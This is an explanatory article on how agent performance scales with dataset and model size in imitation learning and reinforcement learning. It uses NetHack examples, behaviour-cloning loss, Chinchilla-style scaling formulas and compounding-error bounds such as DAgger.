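# How learning scales with dataset size in deep reinforcement learning and imitation learning

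## Demonstrations, agents and the ways a dataset can grow

Imitation learning and deep reinforcement learning are two ways of training a neural network to act, for example to play a video game or move a robot arm. Imitation learning trains the network to copy recorded behaviour. Reinforcement learning lets the network act, gives the outcome a numerical reward, and makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Both need data, often billions of decisions, and researchers have tried to measure how much agents improve as the data grows. The idea comes from language models, where prediction error falls along a predictable curve, called a scaling law, as the model and its training text get larger.

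### An agent in a dungeon

NetHack, a single-player computer game from 1987, is a common test bed for this work. The player leads a hero down through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, and then has to escape with it. The game displays everything as text characters in a terminal, and the player controls it from the keyboard. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) introduces an interface through which a program can play the unmodified game. It offers 93 actions, of which 16 are for movement and 77 are commands such as eating, kicking, reading and praying.

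The agent is the program that picks the keys, and its environment is the game. At each step, the environment supplies an observation (the map, a line of text messages, the hero's health and other statistics, and the inventory), the agent chooses an action, and the environment changes in response. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep learning, the policy is a neural network that usually outputs a probability for each available action. If a jackal is one square to the east, a sensible NetHack policy might assign 85% to attacking east, 10% to stepping away, and 5% to the other 91 actions combined.

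The screen never shows the whole game, and the agent may need to remember a staircase three levels up, so a good policy needs some form of memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that keeps an internal state, updates it after every observation, and uses it to choose each action.

One game, from the first keypress to death or victory, is an episode. At each step the environment also issues a reward, a single number. Most NetHack work uses the change in the game's score since the previous step, and the agents in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) train on that reward too. The return is the total over an episode of $T$ steps:

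$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

When the rewards are changes in score, the return is the final score. Küttler and colleagues acknowledge that expert players can win NetHack while deliberately keeping their score low, but they still recommend the score as a proxy for progress because it rises with the depth reached, the enemies killed and the gold collected. The score is also noisy, because the game generates a new dungeon for every episode and a good policy can die early by bad luck. Küttler and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the average over 1,000 episodes in dungeons the agent did not see in training.

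The same terms apply to robots. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the environment as whatever system the agent interacts with, and the reward is again one number per time step.

### Where the data come from

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by playing, using the rewards to adjust its policy, and playing again. The data therefore depend on how good the agent already is. An agent that always dies on the second level, for example, gathers no experience of the tenth. Reinforcement learning also needs an environment that a program can run quickly and many times. Building one takes considerable engineering, as Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) point out in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, and training may then take thousands of years of in-game time.

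In imitation learning, the data exist before training starts. They consist of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of what a demonstrator observed and did while performing the task. Recording them for a video game takes only the game, a recording tool and someone to play. The demonstrator can also be a trained agent. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained expert agents on Atari games by reinforcement learning, recorded about a billion samples from the expert in each game, and trained new networks to copy that expert.

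*Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) released 109,545 NetHack games played by AutoAscend, a hand-written program that won a 2021 NetHack competition, and 1,511,228 games that 48,454 people played on a public server between 2009 and 2020. The AutoAscend files contain the screens, keypresses and score, but the human files contain only the screens. Anyone who wants to imitate the human players must therefore first guess which key produced each change, usually with a second network trained for that purpose.

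Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed recording, as imitation does, but it uses the recorded rewards to look for a policy that scores well, which may differ from the one that made the recording. It can therefore use the AutoAscend files, which include scores, but not the human files as they stand.

### Behaviour cloning and its loss

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats acting as a classification problem: given what the demonstrator had in view, predict what the demonstrator did next. Training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which Tuyls and colleagues define as an average over the demonstrations. For a dataset of $n$ recorded steps it comes to

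$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $t$ numbers the recorded steps from 1 to $n$.
- $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took at step $t$.
- $h_t$ is the history the network receives at that step: the current observation and some or all of what came before it in the same episode.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy those weights produce.
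- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's actual choice.
- $\sum$ adds up the logarithms for all the steps, and dividing by $n$ gives their average. The minus sign makes the loss positive, since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the network gives 90% probability to the key the demonstrator pressed, the loss for that step is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. A network that spread its probability evenly over NetHack's 93 actions would have a loss of about 4.5.

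The loss does not generally go to zero, even with unlimited data. Suppose that in some position the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, for no reason visible in the history. The best possible network predicts exactly those probabilities, and its loss there is still 0.61. This is the irreducible loss. Mixing players can raise it. If half the games come from a player who always goes left and half from one who always goes right, each player is perfectly predictable alone, but a network that cannot tell them apart has a loss of 0.69. A longer history can help, because earlier moves may reveal which player it is. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) make the related point in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* that predicting people's actions well requires inferring the individual player's skill and state of mind.

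The formula contains no reward term, so the network learns bad moves as readily as good ones, and a low loss means only that it agrees with the demonstrator, however good or bad the demonstrator was. Researchers therefore measure loss and return separately. Computing the loss on held-out recordings takes very little compute. Measuring the return requires letting the agent play, which is slow and expensive in a modern game or on a physical robot. An agent with a low loss can still earn a poor return, partly because of compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the agent into situations that the demonstrations do not cover.

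Loss values from different studies are rarely comparable, because the actions differ. A NetHack action is one key, while a player of a 3D shooter may hold several keys and move the mouse at once. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) split each shooter action into eight parts: four for the keyboard, two for mouse movement and two for mouse buttons. Robot motions are continuous, so Pearce and colleagues cut each dimension of a robot arm's motion into 500 intervals to keep using the classification loss. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, instead use flow matching, which trains the network to turn random noise into a plausible short run of motions and has a different loss.

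### What "more data" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for several quantities that can grow independently.

Pearce and colleagues define dataset size as samples seen, the number of training examples the network processes, including repeats. The definition suits questions about computing budgets, because the computation needed to train a transformer, the type of network they use, is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of inputs it processes. They try to stay in what they call the infinite data regime, where the network never trains on the same example twice, so samples seen equals the number of distinct examples. In practice they allow up to four passes over the data, because work on language modelling found that so few repeats change little.

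Yue and colleagues vary the amount of unique data, which is the number of different examples available, however often training reuses them. They took a fixed pool of about 500 million frames of human play, trained on 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% or all of it, and let each network go through its share repeatedly until it stopped improving or began to overfit, that is, to fit its own examples at the expense of new ones. So "twice the data" can mean twice the training in one paper and twice the recordings in another. Training on more samples takes computing time, while collecting more unique data takes hours of human play, unless the demonstrator is a program. Tuyls and colleagues could expand the AutoAscend collection from about 3 billion samples to about 55 billion by running the program for longer. Park and Levine train on a continuous stream of new demonstrations from scripted robots, which their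 simulator generates at up to 200,000 steps a second, a rate human players cannot match.

Dataset size can also be measured in episodes. Consecutive frames of one game look much alike, so a million frames from a thousand games usually contain more variety than a million frames from ten. The human NetHack collection has almost fourteen times as many games as the AutoAscend collection but fewer than three times as many recorded steps, because most human games are short. The median human game lasts 1,724 steps, against 28,181 for AutoAscend. High-scoring episodes can also be longer than average, so selecting by score keeps a larger share of the frames than of the episodes. In the human recordings of *Ms. Pac-Man* that Kanervisto and colleagues used, the top-scoring 5% of episodes hold 13% of the frames.

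A dataset can also grow by adding demonstrators, which changes the kind of data as well as the amount. The AutoAscend bot chooses its actions by the same rules in every game. Hambro and colleagues describe human players as varying widely in expertise, pursuing different aims (some play for fun or discovery) and sometimes consulting outside help such as the NetHack wiki. The human players' mean score is 127,218 and their median is 836, so the data combine a small number of very long, very successful games with a large number in which beginners died. Demonstrations from many people who differ in skill, style or goals are called heterogeneous.

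Finally, a dataset can cover more levels or more environments. NetHack generates new levels for every episode, although Küttler and colleagues also trained agents on restricted sets of dungeons to test how well they played in others. Most games have a fixed set of levels, so the experimenter has to choose which to include. Pearce and colleagues have one dataset from a single map of the multiplayer game *Bleeding Edge* and another from seven maps. The dataset behind *NitroGen* (2026) is the broadest of these, with 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Fifteen of those games have more than 1,000 hours each, so together they account for at least three-eighths of the footage.

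### Hours, frames, trajectories and tokens

Papers also measure dataset size in different units. A frame is one image. In most of these datasets it comes with one action, and papers also call the pair a sample, a step or a transition. A trajectory is the record of one player's episode. The number of frames in an hour depends on the recording rate. At 20 frames a second, it is 20 × 3,600 = 72,000.

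| Data | Rate per second | One hour of play |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, human players (Kanervisto and colleagues) | 60 | 216,000 frames |
| Simulated robot arm (Park and Levine) | 50 | 180,000 steps |
| Commercial PC games (Yue and colleagues) | 20 | 72,000 frames |
| *Doom* (Kanervisto and colleagues) | 17.5 | 63,000 frames |
| *Bleeding Edge* (Pearce and colleagues) | 10 | 36,000 frames, or about 20 million tokens |

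NetHack has no row because it waits for the player. Its natural unit is the keypress, and an hour means nothing in particular.

Token counts need the most care because they depend on the model's design as well as the data. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. One design in Pearce and colleagues splits each image into 540 tokens and each action into 16, which makes 556 per frame, while another compresses each frame into a single token. The same seven-map dataset therefore contains 906 billion tokens under the first design and 1.63 billion under the second. It can also be counted as 60,986 matches or, since each match has several players, as 530,713 trajectories.

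Published playing times and frame counts do not always match. The same dataset is also reported as 8.6 years of play, which at ten frames a second would be about 2.7 billion frames, not 1.63 billion. Yue and colleagues report more than 650 million frames for 8,300 hours, although 20 frames a second would give about 598 million. Discrepancies of this size hardly matter when datasets differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but they are a reason to compare amounts within a study before comparing them across studies.

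### Larger networks and unequal players

Larger and deeper networks generally gain more from larger datasets. A small network can learn only a limited number of distinctions, so past some point extra demonstrations hardly change it. A large network can keep learning to separate cases that look alike but call for different actions, provided it has enough examples of each. With too few, it can memorise them instead. It therefore makes sense to increase model size and data together, and much of the research is about how much to increase each.

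Some of the cleanest evidence for this comes from demonstrations by a single expert policy. Tuyls and colleagues use AutoAscend in NetHack and one trained agent in each Atari game. They note that demonstrations can come from several people, some of them poor players, but they leave human NetHack games to future work, partly because the keypresses are missing, though they cite the mixture of skill levels as a reason to study them. Park and Levine add that human demonstrations differ in structure from earlier scripted ones. People keep to narrow paths, their next movement depends on what they were already doing, and they solve the same task by different strategies.

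Increasing network size might help more when the demonstrations come from many players than when they come from a single expert, because a large network can learn many styles of play and recognise which one it is watching. But the loss weights a beginner's frames the same as an expert's, so a network that copies the mixed data more exactly may only become a better imitation of an average player.

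## How prediction error falls as data and model size grow

Most of what researchers know about how loss falls with scale comes from language models. A language model predicts the next piece of text much as a behaviour-cloning policy predicts the next action, and both usually train on cross-entropy loss. Studies of agents therefore adopted the formulas and methods of language modelling, although some of the underlying assumptions suit recorded play less well than text.

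### Why small networks stop improving and large ones overfit

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, divide a trained network's loss into three parts:

- The irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have.
- The approximation error, which is the extra loss of the best possible network of a given size, even with unlimited data.
- The estimation error, which is the further loss from learning with a limited number of examples and training steps.

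More demonstrations reduce only the estimation error. Suppose the irreducible loss is 0.50. A small policy with an approximation error of 0.30 and an estimation error of 0.04 has a loss of 0.84, and more data cannot bring it below 0.80. A large policy trained on the same demonstrations might have an approximation error of 0.05 and an estimation error of 0.32. Its loss of 0.87 is slightly higher, but more data could reduce it to almost 0.55.

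Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured this plateau in German-to-English translation in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks of 17 million and 48 million parameters on increasing shares of 4.5 million sentences. Each network's error fell as a power law towards a constant, which they interpret as the error left once the network has used up its capacity.

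A large network trained on little unique data can instead overfit. If the demonstrator prayed only three times in the recordings, always on the fourth dungeon level, the network can learn to pray on the fourth level. That rule fits the recordings but is useless in a new game. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models on fractions of a 22-billion-token collection of web text. With a small fraction, adding parameters stopped helping and the larger models began to overfit. The researchers estimate that the data needed to avoid this grows as the 0.74 power of model size, so a network eight times larger needs roughly five times the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a network capacity-limited if it is too small for its data and data-limited if it is too large.

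### What depth adds to width

A network's width is how many numbers it passes from one layer to the next, and its depth is how many layers it has. A standard transformer with width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, so doubling the width quadruples the parameter count, while doubling the depth doubles it.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that width and depth reduce different errors. A narrow network has to represent more features than each layer has room for, so the features interfere with each other. A shallow network may represent the situation well but transform it into a prediction poorly. Their formula has a separate term for each error, one proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is width, and one proportional to $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is depth, so widening a network doesn't reduce the error from having too few layers.

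*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most layers in language models make similar small corrections. Errors partly cancel when many layers contribute, as they do in an average of many noisy measurements. This differs from the intuitive picture of depth as a chain of reasoning, in which early layers recognise a monster and later ones work out whether to flee.

A model's ratio of width to depth has little effect on its loss unless the ratio is extreme. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Liu and Gore estimated that the best ratio of width to depth for one family of models is about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss (the part above the irreducible floor) by less than 5%. These results are all for text. Tuyls and colleagues varied both width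 and depth in NetHack but only width in Atari.

### Loss against unique data

For a network large enough not to be the bottleneck, the standard formula is

$$L(D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of unique data, $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, and the second term is the reducible loss. The constant $D_c$ is the amount of data at which the reducible loss would equal 1. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the reducible loss falls as $D$ grows. On logarithmic axes, a plot of the reducible loss against $D$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

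If $\alpha = 0.25$, halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/\alpha} = 2^4 = 16$ times the data. Suppose 1,000 hours of play give a loss of 0.90, of which 0.50 is irreducible and 0.40 reducible. With 16,000 hours, the reducible loss falls to 0.20 and the total to 0.70. With 256,000 hours, they fall to 0.10 and 0.60. Each halving takes 16 times as much additional data as the one before and lowers the loss by half as much.

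Halving the error takes 4 times as much data when the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 1,024 times as much when it is 0.1. Learning theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, increasing the size of the network along with the data. Better network designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not increase the exponent.

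According to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), the irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data, or how unpredictable the data are even to an ideal predictor, and the reducible loss approximates the distance between the network's probabilities and the true ones. For the demonstrator who goes left 70% of the time, a network that predicts 50% for each side has a loss of 0.69, of which 0.61 is irreducible and 0.08 is reducible.

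The irreducible loss $L_\infty$ is difficult to estimate from training runs because no run gets close to it. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted two formulas to the same grid of language-model runs. Both fit closely, but the common formula put the irreducible loss at 0.45, and one with a single extra exponent put it at 0.03. They conclude that the runs determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible and how much is still slowly shrinking. An irreducible loss fitted to human play is therefore weak evidence of how unpredictable the players were.

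### Loss against model size and data together

When both the network and the data can grow, the usual formula is the one Hoffmann and colleagues introduced:

$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $A$, $B$ and the two exponents are constants fitted to training runs. The second term is the approximation error and the third is the estimation error. $D$ now means the number of samples seen in training. This is nearly the same as the amount of unique data when training large language models, but it may not be when the dataset is a few thousand hours of human play.

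Since training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each input, a budget of $C$ operations ties $N$ and $D$ together:

$$C = 6ND$$

For text, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted $L_\infty = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha_N = 0.34$ and $\alpha_D = 0.28$. With these values, DeepMind's language model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has an approximation error of 0.052 and an estimation error of 0.251. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its approximation error is slightly higher, at 0.083, but its estimation error is much lower, at 0.163. Gopher's split of computation between parameters and tokens therefore gives a higher total error.

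The best split, called compute-optimal, is the point where a slightly larger network would lower the approximation error by exactly as much as the loss of data would raise the estimation error. Substituting $D = C/6N$ into the formula and minimising gives

$$N_{opt} \propto C^{a}, \quad D_{opt} \propto C^{b}, \quad a = \frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_N + \alpha_D}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_N + \alpha_D}$$

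If the estimation error falls quickly with data ($\alpha_D$ is large), then $a$ is large and most additional computation should go into a bigger network, because a modest amount of extra data is enough to reduce the estimation error in step with the approximation error.

### The equal-compute method

Researchers can also find the best split without trusting the formula, by a method that Hoffmann and colleagues call IsoFLOP profiles:

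1. Fix a budget, for example $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations.
2. Train networks of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows. A network of 100 million parameters gets 1 trillion tokens, one of 1 billion gets 100 billion, and one of 10 billion gets 10 billion.
3. Plot the final loss against network size. The points form a valley, since the smallest networks lack capacity and the largest have seen too little data. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget.
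4. Repeat for other budgets.
5. Plot the best sizes against the budgets on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Its slope is $a$. The same plot for the number of tokens gives $b$.

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine computation budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest, and found exponents of $a = 0.49$ for network size and $b = 0.51$ for data. Two other methods gave $a = 0.50$, $b = 0.50$ and $a = 0.46$, $b = 0.54$. Because both exponents are close to 0.5, 100 times the computation should go toward a network about 10 times larger and about 10 times the data.

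As Pearce and colleagues point out, the exponents must sum to 1. If $C = 6ND$ and the best $N$ grows as $C^a$, then $D = C/6N$ must grow as $C^{1-a}$. The sum is therefore not evidence of a good fit, and the only finding is how the total is split between $N$ and $D$.

Tuyls and colleagues applied the method to behaviour cloning, with up to 12 network sizes per Atari game, 10 in NetHack, and budgets from $10^{14}$ to $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. They found clear valleys in held-out loss. The rule $C = 6ND$ holds for their NetHack agents, which are transformers, but not for their Atari agents, whose convolutional networks reuse each parameter many times per image.

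Pearce and colleagues saved computation by training each network once and recording which network had the lowest loss at each budget. This works only if training continues past the point where a larger network would have done better. Some of their behaviour-cloning runs stopped before that point, so for those they fitted the formula instead. Their values of $a$ for behaviour cloning range from 0.32 to 0.66, depending on the fitting method and on how the network takes in images.

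### How the language-model rule has changed

Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to plan training runs, and they recommended putting most new computation into model size. They estimated $a = 0.73$ and $b = 0.27$, so ten times the computation would be used to train a network about five times larger on only about twice the data. Several laboratories followed this pattern. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla then outperformed both on a large range of tests, which persuaded the field that $a$ and $b$ should be about equal.

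Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to a training schedule that Kaplan's group had kept fixed for runs of every length. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to the parameter count, from which Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding table. This table turns tokens into vectors and makes up a large share of a small network's parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that another group traced the gap to the computation in the last layer, the length of the warm-up phase and the tuning of the optimiser.

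*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula fit in the Chinchilla analysis had stopped before it converged, and that rounding the published constants biased the formula's predictions. The corrected fit agrees with Chinchilla's other two methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms the original guidance.

How parameters are counted also matters for agents, because many are small enough for the counting method to change the result. Tuyls and colleagues count only the parts of the network they enlarge, while Pearce and colleagues count embeddings and, in one design, a fixed-size image encoder. Their exponents are therefore not strictly comparable.

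The Chinchilla result also became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train a smaller model on far more data than the rule suggests, because a small model takes less compute to run. Designers of a policy that must choose ten or twenty actions a second have the same reason to prefer a small model. The number 20 means little for agents, because their token counts depend heavily on the network's design.

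The newest criticism concerns the formula. Because it adds two separate terms, it implies that a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small network as for a large one. Videau and colleagues tested this on two grids of language-model runs and found that the gain from data does grow with network size. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power $k$:

$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}\right)^{k}$$

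With $k = 1$, the new formula is the same as the old one. The fitted values of $k$ were between 0.31 and 0.45. For runs well beyond the fitted range on the paper's own grid, the new formula had an average prediction error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the old formula. The old formula did worst where model size and data were most out of balance.

This directly supports the claim that larger networks gain more from larger datasets, although the strength of the support varies. On the original Chinchilla measurements and on a set of models trained on code, $k$ was 0.77 to 0.90, close to the old formula. The advice on allocation is also unsettled, because as budgets grow, the best number of tokens per parameter decreases on one of the two main grids and increases on the other.

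### Where the power laws come from

Researchers have fitted power laws to loss for years without agreeing on what causes them. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues propose an explanation that distinguishes two kinds of scaling behaviour.

They call a network's improvement variance-limited when the dataset is much larger than the network. Training on different samples of data then gives slightly different networks, and the loss from this variation shrinks in proportion to $1/D$, where $D$ is the dataset size. Because the exponent is 1, each doubling of the data halves the remaining gap to the plateau. In their experiments, networks of about 1,000 parameters followed this rule regardless of their design or the data. A small network's loss therefore levels off quickly, and at a high value.

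Improvement is resolution-limited when the network is large and the data are scarce. Suppose the examples lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions, and the network predicts well near examples it has seen. The typical distance from a new case to the nearest known example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, so halving that distance takes $2^d$ times the data. The exponent $\alpha$ is therefore small when $d$ is large. Bahri and colleagues tested this by training networks to copy the labels another network gave to inputs of a chosen dimension, and found an exponent close to $4/d$. By that rule, $\alpha = 0.25$ would correspond to 16 dimensions. The match was less clear for ordinary image collections.

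*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that both behaviours occur at once. Error falls with the slow, data-dependent exponent in whichever of data and model size is the bottleneck, and with an exponent of 1 in the other.

In one of the image experiments, merging 100 image categories into broader groups left the exponent unchanged, whereas adding noise to the images changed it strongly. If the same held for predicting a player's actions, the exponent would depend more on the situations in the recordings than on how finely the researcher divides the actions. However, the theory assumes that the correct answer is certain and varies smoothly with the input. Human demonstrators are not perfectly predictable, and in NetHack a jackal one square away looks almost the same on the screen as one two squares away but can call for a different key.

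In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not, and that the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the $k$-th most common skill matters in a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(s+1)}$. After the network learns $n$ skills, its reducible loss is then proportional to $n^{-s}$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to $N$, so the exponent for model size is $s$. If the network needs some minimum number of examples that use a skill to learn it, rare skills need far larger datasets, and the exponent for data is $s/(s+1)$. With $s = 1/3$, the data exponent is 0.25, the value in the worked example.

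Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 versions of a small logic puzzle, which appeared in the training data with power-law frequencies. Networks learned each version abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. Language models fit the idea less neatly, since their loss on most individual tokens fell gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens draws on several skills at once.

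The skills account is easy to picture for recorded play, where walking down a corridor is common and praying at the right moment is rare. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the pattern in AlphaZero agents, which learn board games by playing against themselves. The frequencies of board positions followed a power law both in the agents' games and in games of random legal moves, which suggests that the branching of the game produces the pattern. The agents predicted the winner most accurately in the most common positions, as the account requires, but accuracy declined gradually with rarity, with no sharp boundary between learned and unlearned positions. Neumann and Gros knew of no complete theory of scaling for any form of reinforcement learning, and they tested predictions of outcomes, not of a demonstrator's moves.

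The origin of scaling laws is still debated for language models too, according to *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026). *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from how much extra context helps in guessing the next word, which would have to be measured separately for each game. Liu and Gore argue that the data hardly affect the exponent. They put it near 1/3, which means that halving the error takes about 8 times as much data. They attribute this value to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because it slows learning as the network becomes confident.

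Behaviour cloning with a classification loss normally uses softmax too, but the argument applies only when the right prediction is usually close to certain. Liu and Gore accept that exponents may otherwise depend on the data. A bot that follows fixed, hand-written rules comes much closer to meeting this condition than a crowd of players who would each act differently in the same position.

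## Why more demonstrations lead to better play

The loss covers only situations the demonstrator reached, but an agent playing by itself also shapes the situations it will face next. Suppose an expert NetHack player always retreats at half health. A network that copies the expert but retreats two turns late may end up beside a soldier ant with three hit points left, a position that appears in none of the recordings. The network has to guess there, and a bad guess leads to positions even less like the recorded ones. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced this compounding error to supervised learning's assumption that training and test cases come from the same source, which fails in imitation because the agent's own policy produces the test cases.

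An average error also doesn't show where the mistakes occur. Two policies might each press a wrong key once in 10,000 steps but get very different scores, because one takes a longer route down a corridor while the other attacks a shopkeeper.

### How one mistake can cost a whole episode

Ross and Bagnell proved that the cost of small errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, the agent can lose at most one unit of reward per step, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of the expert's situations in which the network picks a different action. Then:

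1. Until its first mistake, the agent passes through exactly the situations that the expert would, so the error rate $\epsilon$ applies.
2. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is therefore at most $\epsilon T$.
3. In the worst case the agent never recovers and loses all the remaining reward, which is at most $T$.
4. The expected loss is at most $\epsilon T \times T = \epsilon T^2$.

With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the agent agrees with the expert 99.99% of the time. It makes a mistake in at most 10% of episodes and loses at most 1,000 steps' reward in each of them, so its average loss per episode is up to 100 steps' reward. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be at most 0.1 of one step's reward.

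The loss reaches the full 100 steps' reward only if all the mistakes fall on the first step. If they are equally likely at every step, a calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and the agent loses the reward for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss here is about 48 steps' reward, and it still grows roughly as the square of $T$.

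The loss can never exceed $T$, so the bound gives no information once $\epsilon$ is above $1/T$. The AutoAscend bot's median NetHack game lasts 28,181 steps, so the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 28,000 for the bound to be informative. The bound is pessimistic for NetHack because most wrong keypresses do little harm.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

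1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy play, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The dataset then includes the positions that the learner's mistakes lead to, along with how the expert would recover from them. In the simplest version, the expert controls the game only in the first round. The algorithm also allows the expert to take some actions in later rounds, because an early policy can reach positions that a better one never would.

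How much this helps depends on a quantity $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations that the policy itself reaches, its expected loss is at most $uT\epsilon$ higher than the expert's. In the proof, the expert first plays the whole episode, and the learner then takes over one more step at a time. Each of these $T$ changes adds at most $u$ to the loss, and only when the two disagree.

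With $u = 5$ and the same $T$ and $\epsilon$ as before, the bound is 0.5 steps' reward instead of 100. But $\epsilon$ in the DAgger bound is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, which is usually harder to make small than the earlier $\epsilon$. A small $u$ also assumes that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back in a few steps, so $u$ is small. In NetHack, one wrong key can kill the hero permanently, so $u$ can be close to $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

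Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed the earlier methods in both games. But DAgger needs an expert who is still available. Researchers can't ask the 48,454 people in the human NetHack collection what they would have done in an agent's position, though they can at least run AutoAscend again.

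### Rare situations

When the agent can't ask an expert what to do, more demonstrations reduce the error largely by covering more situations. If a situation arises in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance that it is missing from $m$ independent demonstrations is $(1-p)^m$. The table uses $p = 1/1{,}000$. Its last column shows how many situations missing from the demonstrations the agent meets per episode, on average, if the game has 1,000 different situations with this value of $p$.

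| Demonstrations | Chance that a given situation is missing | Unseen situations met per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

Each situation matters little on its own, but a long game has many of them. An agent trained on 100 demonstrations meets something new in most episodes. Even with 5,000 demonstrations, each situation appears only about five times on average, which may be too few for a network to learn a good response.

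The formula also implies that more recordings of the same expert cannot add positions the expert never reaches. If the expert never lets the hero fall to three hit points, $p$ is zero, and the position will be missing from the dataset however many games the expert plays. More demonstrations then make the agent less likely to fall that low, but they contain no examples of how to recover.

Rajaraman and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general result. They treat the game as a list of $S$ separate situations, called states, with no resemblance between them, and let the learner use a different rule at each time step. A state with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)^m$ to the chance of meeting something unseen. That product is largest when $p$ is about $1/m$, so with 1,000 demonstrations the worst gaps are the states that come up about once in 1,000 episodes. The product is never more than about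 $0.37/m$, and adding up all the states gives an error rate of at most about $S/m$. Combined with the quadratic bound, the expected gap to the expert is at most about

$$\frac{S\,T^2}{m}$$

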